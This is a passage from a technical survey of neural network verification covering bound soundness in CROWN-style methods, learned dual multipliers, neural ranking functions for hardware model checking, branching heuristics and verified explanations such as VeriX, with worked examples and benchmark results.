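With the forbidden slope a = 1.5, the x terms cancel and the formula gives an invalid lower bound of 1. A verifier that accepted this bound would return "holds" for a false specification.

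Without the limit on a, gradient ascent would lead straight to this error. As a rises from 0, the formula's value rises by 4 for each unit of slope, and it continues at the same rate past a = 1. Its highest value over all slopes is the false bound at a = 1.5, which a better optimiser would reach sooner. An optimiser raises whatever number the program computes, so if the program permits an invalid value that scores well, optimisation makes that value more likely to turn up.

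The trusted base therefore includes the line of code that limits the slope a, but not the optimiser. If the program takes a step and computes the bound before resetting the slope, the bound it reports may come from a forbidden value. The trusted base also includes the rule for choosing the upper or lower line, the calculation of l and u, and the arithmetic, where rounding can make a computed bound slightly too high.

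When the limit is in place, the failed proof still provides a candidate counterexample. Li and colleagues point out that the input that minimises the linear bound is a natural choice, and that the verifier can read it directly from the signs of the coefficients. Here the coefficient of x is negative, so the candidate is x = 4. The network outputs −1 at that input, so the verifier can return "violated".

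### Multipliers for split neurons

Plain CROWN and α-CROWN ignore the conditions that a split places on the inputs, which is why the fast method got stuck on an impossible case in an earlier example. In that case, x lies between −2 and 2, the first ReLU receives x and is inactive, and the second receives x − 1 and is active. The computed margin, 1.5 − x, falls to −0.5.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) brings the split conditions back by adding a penalty term to the linear function for each split neuron. For a neuron with input z, the term is β·z if the split makes the neuron inactive (z ≤ 0) and −β·z if the split makes it active (z ≥ 0). Each multiplier β can be any number ≥ 0, so neither term can be positive inside the case.

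For the impossible case, with β₁ for the first neuron and β₂ for the second, the function becomes

1.5 − x + β₁x − β₂(x − 1).

With both multipliers at zero, the minimum over x from −2 to 2 is −½, as before. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.5, which is positive, so the verifier discards the case. The multipliers don't have to be optimal, since β₁ = 0.5 with β₂ = 0 already gives a bound of 0.5. Raising both multipliers together, with β₁ = 1 + β₂, makes the bound 1.5 + β₂, which grows without limit. In this method, an unlimited bound means that the case is impossible.

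The reason that every permitted choice is valid is a short chain of inequalities. Let L(x) be the linear function built from the lines with slopes a, and let p(x) be the sum of the penalty terms. For every input x in the case,

m(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ L(x) + p(x) ≥ the minimum of L + p over the whole input region.

The first step holds because the lines lie on the correct sides of each ReLU. The second holds because p(x) is zero or negative inside the case. The third holds because the minimum over a region cannot exceed the value at any point in that region. In a deep network, the method adds each penalty when it reaches that neuron's layer and then continues backward, so every step still lowers the expression or leaves it unchanged.

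This is an instance of weak duality. A constrained optimisation problem has a dual problem, in which multipliers replace the constraints. Weak duality is the theorem that every permitted set of multipliers gives a bound on the original problem's optimum. Finding the best multipliers may be hard, but using a set requires only that it be permitted. Poorly optimised multipliers give a looser bound, which can lead to more splits or a timeout.

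A negative multiplier invalidates the second step of the chain. Suppose a split makes a neuron with input x active, x can be as large as 1, and the margin in that case is ½ − x. The true minimum is −½. With β = −1, the penalty term −βx equals x and cancels the −x in the margin, so the formula returns a false lower bound of ½. The program must therefore also keep each β nonnegative.

Wang and colleagues prove that with the best slopes and multipliers, and with l and u fixed, the method's bound equals the optimum of the linear program that includes the split conditions. The bound can be tighter if the method tunes the limits l and u as well. That larger problem is non-convex, so gradient ascent may miss the best solution. It also has so many variables that Wang and colleagues make neurons in the same layer share them. Neither a suboptimal solution nor the sharing makes the method unsound. However,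 their proof of completeness assumes that the method reaches the optimum once every unstable neuron has been split, so a poor optimiser could leave a case undecided.

The evaluation of β-CROWN used three image classifiers, with 100 questions each and a limit of one hour per question. On the smallest network, a verifier that used linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the questions. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. It examined about 510,000 cases per question at under half a millisecond each, while the linear-program verifier examined about 1,000 at more than two seconds each. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since β-CROWN runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

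Another test used 200 images of handwritten digits and a network trained to resist attacks. Plain CROWN, without any splitting, verified 1% of the images, while β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 70.5%. No sound verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, because the network misclassified the remaining images or attacks found counterexamples for them. Both methods are sound, so the gap between them shows how much a verifier's usefulness can depend on parts that don't affect its soundness.

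### Learned bounds

If the proof works with any permitted multipliers, a neural network can propose them. In *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle (2022) trained one to do this for a slightly different dual problem.

That dual starts from the triangle relaxation and cuts the network between layers. Each neuron's input then has two copies, A at the previous layer's output and B at the ReLU's input. The dual drops the requirement that the copies be equal and instead adds ρ·(B − A) to the quantity being minimised, with one multiplier ρ for each neuron. The pieces between the cuts become small, separate problems that are quick to solve.

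Any real behaviour of the network has B = A, so the added term is zero and leaves the objective unchanged. Dropping the requirement that B = A only adds candidates, which can lower the minimum but not raise it. The result is therefore a valid lower bound for every ρ, positive or negative. A programmer cannot make the bound invalid by forgetting to restrict ρ, but the code that solves the small problems must still be correct.

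Such bounds don't require relaxing the network first. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes an older dual, by Dvijotham and colleagues, that attaches multipliers to the network's exact equations. The exact problem is non-convex, but weak duality still holds.

The usual way to improve ρ is supergradient ascent, which moves ρ in the direction of the disagreement B − A and can take hundreds of steps. Jaeckle replaced this direction with the output of a graph neural network, which operates on points joined by links. The points correspond to the neurons of the network being verified, and the links to its weights. For each neuron, the graph network receives four numbers (the current ρ, the two copies and their difference), passes information forward and backward through the layers, and returns a change to ρ. Jaeckle proves that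 this design can reproduce supergradient ascent exactly if training finds the right weights, so in principle it can do at least as well.

Training rewarded high bounds over a run of 100 steps and used easy questions about the smallest of three image classifiers. Jaeckle first collected cases by running branch and bound with ordinary ascent, then ran it again with the partly trained network to collect the kinds of cases that result from the network's own bounds. The whole process took 72 hours.

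The trained network is not guaranteed to improve a bound, and Jaeckle expected it to diverge on some cases. The verifier compares each case's new bound with the bound of the case it was split from. If the improvement is too small, the verifier uses ordinary ascent for that case and all its descendants. This fail-safe protects the running time but is not needed for soundness, because even a diverging network's multipliers give valid bounds.

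| Network under verification | Ordinary ascent: mean time, timeouts | Learned ascent: mean time, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base (used in training) | 277 s, 4.5% | 220 s, 2.9% |
| Wide (not used in training) | 624 s, 12.9% | 514 s, 10.2% |
| Deep (not used in training) | 242 s, 4.0% | 215 s, 2.8% |

The gains are modest, between 11% and 21% of the running time. On the smallest network, the saving is 58 seconds per question, so it takes about 4,500 questions to recover the 72 hours spent on training. Adding a second learned network to choose the splits cut the mean times much further, to 131, 269 and 76 seconds.

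Methods without learning could also improve the multipliers, and at least one worked better at the time. On a set of competition questions about the same three networks, Jaeckle reports mean times of 480, 317 and 91 seconds for the version with both learned parts. On what appears to be the same set, Wang and colleagues report 118, 78 and 6 seconds for β-CROWN, which uses plain gradient ascent and a hand-written splitting rule. The timings come from separate papers and perhaps different machines, but the gap is large.

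*Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) goes further than earlier work in letting a network supply the bound. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Branch and bound needs upper bounds for this problem, and these usually come from a slow solver. The paper replaces the solver with a graph neural network that predicts a dual solution and is designed so that every prediction satisfies the dual constraints. The complete search ran up to 10.6 times as fast as the same search with the commercial solver Mosek, and its answers remained exact.

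### Neural networks as certificates for hardware

A learned proposal can also be an entire proof that a separate program must check. In the following work, the system being verified is a digital circuit, and a neural network is the certificate.

Model checking determines whether every possible run of a system satisfies a specification about its behaviour over time. Such specifications combine safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Testing cannot establish liveness, since the good event might still occur after any finite run.

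The classical proof of liveness uses a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state of the system. If the number drops at every step until the good event occurs, and cannot drop forever, the event must eventually occur.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 and then empties. Part of the specification is that the buffer is full infinitely often, so a run violates it if the buffer is never full after some point. The ranking function for this part is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus one. It drops by one at every step on which the buffer is not full and can never go below 1, so the buffer cannot stay short of full forever. After the buffer is full, the function jumps from 1 to 14, which is harmless because a run in which the buffer has just been full is not violating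 the specification.

For larger circuits, their method trains a small neural network to be the ranking function:

1. Translate the negation of the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that runs alongside the circuit and marks certain steps. A run violates the specification only if the automaton marks infinitely many of its steps.
2. Simulate the circuit and automaton from random starting states and record pairs of consecutive states.
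3. Train the network so that its output never rises from one state to the next, and falls by at least a fixed amount at every marked step. Training must bring the total error on the recorded pairs to exactly zero.
4. Round the network's weights so that it computes with integers only.
5. Ask an SMT solver whether the circuit has any possible step, recorded or not, at which the rounded network breaks these rules.

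If the solver proves that no such step exists, the specification holds for runs of any length, because the circuit has finitely many states, so the network's output has a lowest value and cannot keep falling. The solver only has to check single steps, which is much easier than checking whole runs. It also checks the rounded network, so it detects when rounding spoils the ranking function.

If the solver finds a bad step, the candidate ranking function is invalid, but the specification remains undecided. The method then adds the step to the training data and retrains. Retraining was necessary for only four tasks in the experiments, because the random runs already covered most of the unusual cases.

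The method completed 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57. The method was much slower on some easy problems, taking minutes on one design that other tools finished in under a second. It completed none of the ten tasks on a video controller, because training settled on networks whose error was small but not zero. The method gave no answer for these tasks, whereas a system that accepted a low training error would have given an answer without a proof.

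The verifier has to check that the proposal is valid, which took longer than training on 97% of the tasks. In α-CROWN, by contrast, computing a bound from new slopes takes little work, and the bound needs no further check.

### Adding safety

The 2024 method requires the ranking function to work in every state, including states the circuit can never reach. Some correct circuits have no such function, because they would misbehave forever if started in an unreachable state. Safety properties raise the same difficulty, since proving that a bad state never occurs means separating it from the reachable states.

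The remedy is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, make one network serve as both the invariant and the ranking function. Call its output V. A state belongs to the invariant if V is at most some threshold κ. The checker has to establish two conditions:

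- V is at most κ in every starting state.
- At every step from a state where V is at most κ, V does not rise, and at a marked step it falls by at least 1.

Under the second condition, V does not rise, so a run that starts below the threshold stays below it, which makes the set an invariant. V also falls at marked steps, so a run can contain only finitely many marked steps, and therefore no reachable run violates the specification.

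This version starts with no training data. The optimisation solver Gurobi searches for integer weights that satisfy the conditions on the steps collected so far. An SMT solver then searches for steps, or starting states, that break the conditions, and adds them to the collection. The two alternate until the SMT solver finds none. If Gurobi cannot find suitable weights, the method enlarges the network, up to five times. Starting from random runs instead gave no benefit.

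The extended test set had 634 tasks. On the 209 that combined safety and liveness, the new method completed 172 and nuXmv completed 154. On the 219 pure liveness tasks, the new method completed 192, compared with 180 for nuXmv and 172 for the 2024 method. On the 206 pure safety tasks, the new method completed 190, while nuXmv and ABC each completed all of them. Results varied by design. On one design, the new method solved none of the 16 liveness tasks, while the 2024 method solved 15.

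Results for the 2024 method also differ between the two papers. It completed none of the ten video controller tasks in the first paper and nine in the second, while on another design the number it completed fell from 14 to three. Whatever the cause, the difference affects which specifications the method can prove, but any proof that passes the check is equally valid.

Gurobi, which proposed the weights, failed to return a usable result on 13% of the tasks. Only two of these failures were timeouts. In the others, it crashed, found no weights within the allowed range, or returned weights that proved numerically wrong when another program evaluated them. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried three SMT solvers in its place. Their completion rates ranged from 81% with MathSAT to 96% with Z3, though Gurobi was about seven times as fast as Z3 on the tasks it solved.

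A program that only proposes weights is outside the trusted base, as are the simulator and the training software in the 2024 method. The trusted base consists of the program that turns the specification into an automaton, the translation of the circuit and the network into logical formulas, and the SMT solver that checks those formulas. If the translation left out one of the circuit's possible steps, the solver could accept a ranking function that fails on that step.

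## Heuristics that choose where to split

A ranking function ends up inside the proof, so a solver has to check it. A rule for choosing splits only affects how many cases the proof contains, but that number can vary enormously. Take the margin

m = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −10 and 10.

The first two terms add up to x when x is positive and to 0 otherwise, and ReLU(y) is never negative. The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, and the specification m > 0 holds. A relaxation cannot show this straight away because it has to replace ReLU(x), which has a negative weight, with the upper line (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this line is 0.5 too high, so the best bound the relaxation allows is −0.4.

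Splitting at x = 0 removes the error. When x is positive, the first two ReLUs are active and the margin is x + ReLU(y) + 0.1. When x is negative, both return 0. The bound is 0.1 in each half, so the search ends after three nodes (the original case and its two halves).

Suppose the verifier splits on ReLU(y) first, because y has the widest range. Fixing that neuron leaves the bound at −0.4 in both halves, since the error comes from x. The verifier must then split each half on x, for a total of seven nodes. If the network has k idle neurons like ReLU(y) and the verifier splits on all of them before x, the tree has 2^(k+2) − 1 nodes. That is 4,095 nodes for k = 10 and about 4.2 million for k = 20. In every case, the verifier returns "holds" if it has time to finish.

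### Widths and gradients

The simplest rule halves the input with the widest range. In the example, it keeps halving y until y's range is narrower than x's. This helps where y is clearly positive, because when y lies between 5 and 10, ReLU(y) adds at least 5 and the bound rises to 4.6. Where y is negative, halving it doesn't help, and the verifier cuts that side into eight strips of width 1.25 that each still need a split on x. The whole search takes 41 nodes.

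ReluVal, an early tool, takes account of each input's influence on the output. A common measure of influence multiplies the width of the input's range by the steepest slope the output can have in that direction. At the start, y scores 20 × 1 = 20 and x scores 2 × 1 = 2, so this rule also splits y first. But once y is confined to negative values, the output's slope in the y direction is 0, so the verifier splits x next. The search takes 13 nodes. Neurify similarly uses gradients to rank the ReLUs inside the network.

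Splitting on inputs works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel rarely tightens a bound by much. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on neurons, and most work on splitting rules since 2019 concerns how to rank the neurons.

### Scoring neurons by the error they cause

BaBSR, a rule from the 2019 paper by Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much the bound would improve if the verifier fixed a particular neuron. The main part of the estimate comes from the upper line that CROWN uses for a neuron with a negative weight A. This line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l). The main term of the score is that gap times the size of the weight:

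|A| · u|l| / (u − l) if A is negative, and 0 if A is positive.

The full formula also includes terms for the neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted sum. In the opening example, ReLU(x) has A = −1, l = −1 and u = 1, so it scores 0.5. The other two neurons have positive weights and score 0. BaBSR therefore picks the correct neuron immediately, using only numbers the verifier has already computed.

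The weakness of this score is that it uses the largest gap a neuron can have, even if the proof failed at a point where the gap is small. Li and colleagues measure the gap at the point of failure instead. Their tool, DRG-BaB, starts from x*, the candidate counterexample that a failed linear bound provides. If x* is spurious, the tool looks up the input z* that each neuron receives there, and each neuron with a negative weight scores

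|A| · (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)),

and the verifier splits on the neuron with the highest score. Li and colleagues call the quantity in brackets the directional relaxation gap.

They illustrate it with a neuron that is "wide but tight". Neuron A has inputs between −2 and 18, and neuron B has inputs between −4 and 4. Both have the same weight, say −1. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The upper line for A is 0.9z + 1.8, which gives 9 where the ReLU gives 8, so the gap is 1. The upper line for B is 0.5z + 2, which gives 2 where the ReLU gives 0, so the gap is 2. The narrower neuron does more damage, and splitting on it is the better choice. (The paper sets both weights to +1, for which its own score would be zero.)

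This is a good argument against choosing by width, but not against BaBSR, which also favours B because its main term is 1.8 for A and 2.0 for B. The two rules disagree when the point of failure moves. If B's input at that point were 4, its gap would be zero, but its BaBSR term would still be 2.0.

DRG-BaB gives neurons with positive weights a score of zero because α-CROWN can already reduce their error by tuning the slope of the lower line. α-CROWN cannot move the upper line, so only a split can remove the error from that line. Li and colleagues tested this reasoning by adding the lower-line gaps back into the score. On the questions that both versions solved, the average number of branches rose from 578 to 43,855 for one image classifier, from 227 to 1,334 for another and from 9 to 976 for a third.

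DRG-BaB's splitting rule gives no guidance in the opening example. The relaxation is lowest at x = 0, where ReLU(x) has a gap of 0.5, but DRG-BaB always takes a corner of the input region as x*. The corners here are x = −1 and x = 1, where the upper line meets the ReLU, so every neuron scores zero. This is less likely in a large network, because each neuron combines many inputs, and at a corner of the input region the combined value is usually somewhere in the middle of its range.

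The experiments compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR and with FSB, a slower rule that tries out splits before choosing one. All three ran inside α,β-CROWN.

| Network | BaBSR: mean branches, time | DRG-BaB: mean branches, time | FSB: mean branches, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
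| MNIST ConvBig | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

By these averages, DRG-BaB does worse than BaBSR on two of the four networks, and FSB has the fewest branches on all four. But the averages depend heavily on a few hard questions. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the questions and had the lowest median time of the three rules, at 3.0 seconds, but it lost its advantage on a handful of questions with very large search trees. With DRG-BaB, most questions about the Deep and MNIST networks needed no splitting, so they show little about how well it chooses splits.

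Li and colleagues also replaced |A|, which comes from the relaxation, with the network's ordinary gradient at x*. On the Deep network, this raised the mean number of branches from 8 to 310,939 and the mean time from 7 to 212 seconds. The ordinary gradient misses any neuron that is inactive at x*, even one that loosens the bound by contributing most of the error in the relaxed network.

### Trying a split before choosing it

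Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which dates from 2021 and is the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, compares splits by carrying them out, which takes more computation. It first shortlists neurons by their BaBSR scores. It then splits on each one in a trial run, computes bounds for both halves and chooses the neuron with the best result. In the opening example, a trial split on ReLU(x) gives a bound of 0.1 in both halves, while a trial split on ReLU(y) gives −0.4 in both.

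A split that looks good after one step may lead nowhere, and a less promising one may pay off a step later. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, therefore extend the trial to several levels:

1. Use a cheap score to shortlist some unstable neurons.
2. For each one, save the verifier's state, fix the neuron as active and recompute the bounds. If the trial should go deeper, choose another neuron with a standard rule and split again. Then do the same with the neuron fixed as inactive.
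3. Score the cases at the end of each trial and combine the scores into one number per shortlisted neuron.
4. Restore the saved state and split on the neuron with the highest number.

FSB is the special case with a depth of one.

Davis and colleagues built this into two verifiers. In Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, the score counts how many other unstable neurons a split fixes. If it fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

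ab / (a + b + 1).

The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to finish both halves. A split that fixes five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, while one that fixes nine in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8. In the opening example, splitting on ReLU(x) also fixes ReLU(2x) in both halves and scores 1/3, while splitting on ReLU(y) fixes nothing else and scores 0.

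In α,β-CROWN, the score measures how much the bounds tighten. With S₀ for the immediate score of a split, and S₁ and S₂ for the scores found further down in its two halves, the total is

S₀ + ½ · S₁S₂ / (S₁ + S₂ + 1).

The factor of ½ gives later gains less weight than immediate ones.

All these trials take time, so both versions use lookahead only for the first five levels or rounds of splitting and then return to a faster rule. Mistakes near the top of the tree waste the most computation, because a split that doesn't help duplicates all the work below it.

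In Marabou, each question had a 30-minute limit. Lookahead helped most on a set of 235 specifications that describe patterns of neuron activity, where it raised the number of solved questions from 30 to 47 with BaBSR as the base rule. On 120 questions about networks used in computer systems, lookahead did not change the number solved with BaBSR, but it raised the number solved from 82 to 94 with Marabou's own rule, Pseudo-Impact, which ranks each ReLU by how much previous splits on it helped. On the digit classifiers, the changes were small and sometimes negative, with the number solved falling from 298 to 295 on one network and from 370 to 369 on another.

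The gain from 30 to 47 solved questions, which is the "up to 57%" in the paper's abstract, also depends on a depth setting. Davis and colleagues solved 47 questions with a value of 5, but 36 with each of the values 4, 6 and 8. Every setting they tried beat BaBSR alone, so the improvement is real, but its size is uncertain.

Lookahead slowed Marabou down on one easy question and sped it up on a hard one. The easy question took 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it, because the trials alone took over two seconds. The hard question took 538 seconds without lookahead and 66 seconds with it, including seven seconds of trials.

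In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more questions than FSB across six networks. On the questions that required branch and bound, it reduced the time by 15% to 24% on average. FSB already captures most of the benefit of trial splits, so lookahead had less to add.

### Keeping the bounds from a trial split

The verifier discards most of what it computes in a trial, but some of it can be useful later. Suppose the lower bound on a neuron's input is −1 before the trial, and the trial raises it to 0.5 in one half and 0.2 in the other. Every network input in the case lies in one of the halves, so the neuron's input is at least 0.2 throughout the case. The neuron is therefore always active there, and the verifier never needs to split on it.

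Davis and colleagues call such a fact a lemma. In general, the new lower bound is the smaller of the two halves' lower bounds, and the new upper bound is the larger of their upper bounds. When several trial splits give lower bounds for the same neuron, the verifier can keep the highest, since each is valid on its own.

Lemmas need their own proof because a wrong lemma removes real behaviours of the network from the problem, whereas a wrong trial score can slow the search but doesn't affect the answer. If the lower bounds in the two halves were −0.5 and 0.3 and the program kept the larger one, it would treat the neuron as active everywhere. It would then ignore any input in the first half that makes the neuron inactive, even though that input might be a counterexample. The paper's theorem combines the bounds correctly, but its proof sketch makes this mistake by swapping "maximum" and "minimum".

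A lemma is also valid only in the case where the verifier ran the trial. If that case assumes a neuron is active, the verifier cannot reuse the lemma in the case where the neuron is inactive.

Davis and colleagues use lemmas in Marabou but leave them out of α,β-CROWN, citing soundness. CROWN chooses the slope of a neuron's lower line from the neuron's input range, so a narrower range can produce a looser bound. A common rule sets the slope to 0 if the range extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 otherwise. For inputs between −2 and 1, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0. If the verifier narrows the range to between −0.9 and 1, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −0.9.

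This breaks their theorem's guarantee that the new bounds are at least as tight as the old ones. The lemmas still seem sound, because both slopes give valid bounds, and the smaller of two valid lower bounds, one for each half, is valid for the whole case however the verifier computed them. The verifier could also keep the old bound whenever it was tighter. Leaving lemmas out was cautious and probably did little harm. In Marabou, turning them off did not change the number of solved questions on either benchmark tested, although it raised the average time on one from 115 to 148 seconds.

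### Learned splitting policies

The rules so far all apply a fixed formula, but a program can also learn from earlier searches which splits tend to work. Charon, an early example described in *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019), learns both where to split the input region and which kind of relaxation to use.

Charon first runs a gradient attack on the region. If the attack finds no counterexample, Charon still uses the most dangerous input it found, x*. It describes the current case with four numbers:

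- the distance from the centre of the region to x*
- the margin at x*
- the size of the network's gradient at x*
- the average width of the region.

It multiplies these numbers by a table of learned weights and uses the results to make its choices. It can bound the case with plain intervals or with zonotopes, which are symmetric flat-sided shapes that represent how neurons vary together. It can split either the widest input or the most influential one, at any point between the centre of the region and x*.

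Anderson and colleagues trained the weights on only 12 specifications for an ACAS Xu network. They used Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning parameters when each trial is slow, and scored each set of weights by the time it took to solve the 12 problems, with a penalty for failures. They then applied the policy unchanged to 602 robustness questions about seven image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs compared with the ACAS Xu network's five. A policy this simple could transfer because its four numbers mean the same thing for any network.

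On the 585 questions that the other tools could handle, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Part of this advantage came from the attack, which found 123 counterexamples where ReluVal found none. To isolate the effect of learning, Anderson and colleagues looked only at questions where the specification was true, and there ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% of what Charon solved. But the two tools also use different relaxations, and the experiment did not include a version of Charon with a hand-written policy in place of the learned one. It therefore shows that the whole system worked well on unfamiliar networks, but not how much the learning contributed.

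Charon's "verified" answers are sound, but its "violated" answers can be wrong. To guarantee that the search ends, Charon accepts a candidate input x* as a violation if the margin there is at most δ, a small positive number. It can therefore reject a specification that narrowly holds.

The proof that the search ends also assumes that every cut reduces the region's diameter, the greatest distance between two of its points, by at least some fixed proportion. Keeping the cut away from the region's edge does not ensure this, although Anderson and colleagues say it does. A policy could still halve x₁ forever, like the unfair rule described earlier, and the diameter would never fall below the region's width in x₂. This gap in the proof affects only whether Charon is guaranteed to finish.

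Lu and Kumar, in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, used a much larger learned model and split on neurons. Their graph neural network takes the network being verified as input and learns to imitate strong branching, a rule that tries every possible split and keeps the best. Strong branching makes good choices but is far too slow to use at every step. The learned model needed roughly half as many branches and half as much time as the best hand-written rule at the time. It also worked on harder questions and larger networks than those in its training data. Jaeckle's later system combined a network of this kind with learned bounds. Davis and colleagues object that such methods need training in advance and usually depend on the kinds of problem in the training data. As a compromise, they suggest using a learned model to pick the shortlist and lookahead to make the final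 choice.

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, aim at a narrower setting, in which someone has many related questions about the same network or family of networks. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by receiving rewards or penalties for its actions. At each step, the program sees the bounds and heuristic scores of every unstable neuron, along with the depth of the search, and picks a neuron to split on. When the verifier has finished the resulting subtree, the program receives a penalty of

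(number of splits in the subtree) / (2^k − 1),

where k was the number of unstable neurons before the split. The denominator is the largest number of splits that the subtree could have needed.

Dividing by this number makes penalties comparable between depths, but it also makes most of them tiny. With 40 unstable neurons, a subtree with a million splits incurs a penalty of about one millionth, and one with a thousand splits about a billionth. The program would have to distinguish a disastrous choice from a good one by a difference in the sixth decimal place, which may help explain why learning from scratch did not work. Swisa and Katz had to train the program to imitate existing rules for 5,000 splitting steps before letting it explore on its own for another 40,000. Training took about two hours for each of two sets of ACAS Xu questions and used about 5% of the questions in each set.

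All the methods ran inside Marabou with a one-hour limit per question and used Pseudo-Impact for the first three splits. Polarity, one of the rules compared, favours neurons whose range is evenly balanced around zero.

| Rule | Safety questions: timeouts, mean time | Robustness questions: timeouts, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 23, 693 s | 122, 328 s |
| Polarity | 27, 771 s | 144, 349 s |
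| BaBSR | 25, 776 s | 176, 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 63, 1,347 s | 563, 750 s |

The learned rule is the best in every column, but its margin over good rules is modest. The paper reports savings in average time between 5.88% and 56.20%. The higher figure is against Pseudo-Impact, by far the weakest rule here, while the saving over Polarity is about 10% on the safety questions and 6% on the robustness questions. At that rate, the time saved makes up for the two hours of training after about 90 safety questions or 350 robustness questions. The abstract also mentions a substantial reduction in solver iterations, but the learned rule needed more iterations than Polarity on both sets.

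Swisa and Katz did not test the rule on other kinds of network and leave transfer between architectures to future work.

### Saliency order in verified explanations

The choice of order also matters when a verifier runs a series of queries and each result affects the next. This happens in *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), a system that explains the decisions of image classifiers. A VeriX explanation is a set of pixels such that, if they keep their values, changing each of the other pixels by up to ε is guaranteed not to alter the network's prediction.

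VeriX starts with every pixel fixed and processes them one at a time. For each pixel, it runs a verifier to check whether the network's answer would stay the same if this pixel could vary together with all those already freed. If the verifier proves that it would, VeriX frees the pixel. Otherwise, the pixel becomes part of the explanation.

The explanation is valid whatever order VeriX tries the pixels in, because VeriX frees a pixel only with a proof that covers the entire freed set. If the verifier runs out of time, the pixel stays in the explanation, which may then be larger than necessary but is still valid. Wu and colleagues prove this assuming only that the verifier is sound. If the verifier is also complete, the explanation is minimal, meaning that none of its pixels could be freed in addition to those already free, though a different explanation may be smaller.

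A small example shows how the order changes the result. Suppose a network has three pixels, each of which can change by up to 1, and the margin after changes p, q and r is

3 − 2|p| − |q| − |r|.

If VeriX starts with the first pixel, it can free that pixel because the margin stays at 1 or above. It cannot then free either of the others, because changing the first pixel and one other can bring the margin down to 0, so the explanation is the second and third pixels. If VeriX starts with the second and third pixels, it can free both, and the explanation is the first pixel alone. Both explanations are valid and minimal, but the two-pixel explanation is twice the size of the other.

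VeriX therefore considers the least important pixels first. It estimates a pixel's importance by setting it to zero, or inverting it, and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. For handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. For traffic signs, the averages were closer, at 357 and 384. With a faster but incomplete verifier, the digit explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels with the same order.

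Deleting or inverting a pixel is a large change, whereas the guarantee concerns changes of at most ε. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which replaces the estimate with a calculation that uses ε. VeriX+ lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the network's chosen answer. It then processes the pixels that leave this bound high first. This change alone reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356 for one traffic-sign classifier, and from 106 to 101 for digits, where there was less room for improvement.

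VeriX+ can also test pixels in batches, which saves time without changing the order or the explanation. On the same traffic-sign classifier, batching reduced the average time from 1,431 seconds to 251. Later changes to the order have brought smaller gains. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) compares several orders on small networks that classify traffic signs and everyday objects. The original VeriX order gave markedly larger explanations than the rest, but the paper's own method improved on VeriX+ by at most 9%.

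The guarantee covers the pixels in an explanation but not how many there are, which matters if someone uses the size as evidence. The VeriX+ paper uses explanation size to detect mistakes. For one digit classifier, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong, and a simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence identified errors with 82% accuracy. The link between size and error is empirical, and a different pixel order could strengthen or weaken it.

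*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, July 2026) uses saliency to order pixels for a different guarantee. The guarantee given by its system, ViTaX, covers one particular mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by the size of the gradient of the wrong answer's score, largest first. It then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of the ranking that can all vary by ε without the wrong answer scoring higher than the right one. Any subset of a safe set is also safe, so ViTaX can use binary search. For a 784-pixel image, that takes about ten calls to the verifier, while VeriX makes one per pixel.

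Wang and colleagues prove that the result is the longest safe run for the given ranking, and that a different ranking may give a longer or shorter one. They compared rankings based on saliency, integrated gradients and a random order. Saliency gave the smallest sets and the random order the largest. They consider smaller sets better because such sets are easier to interpret.

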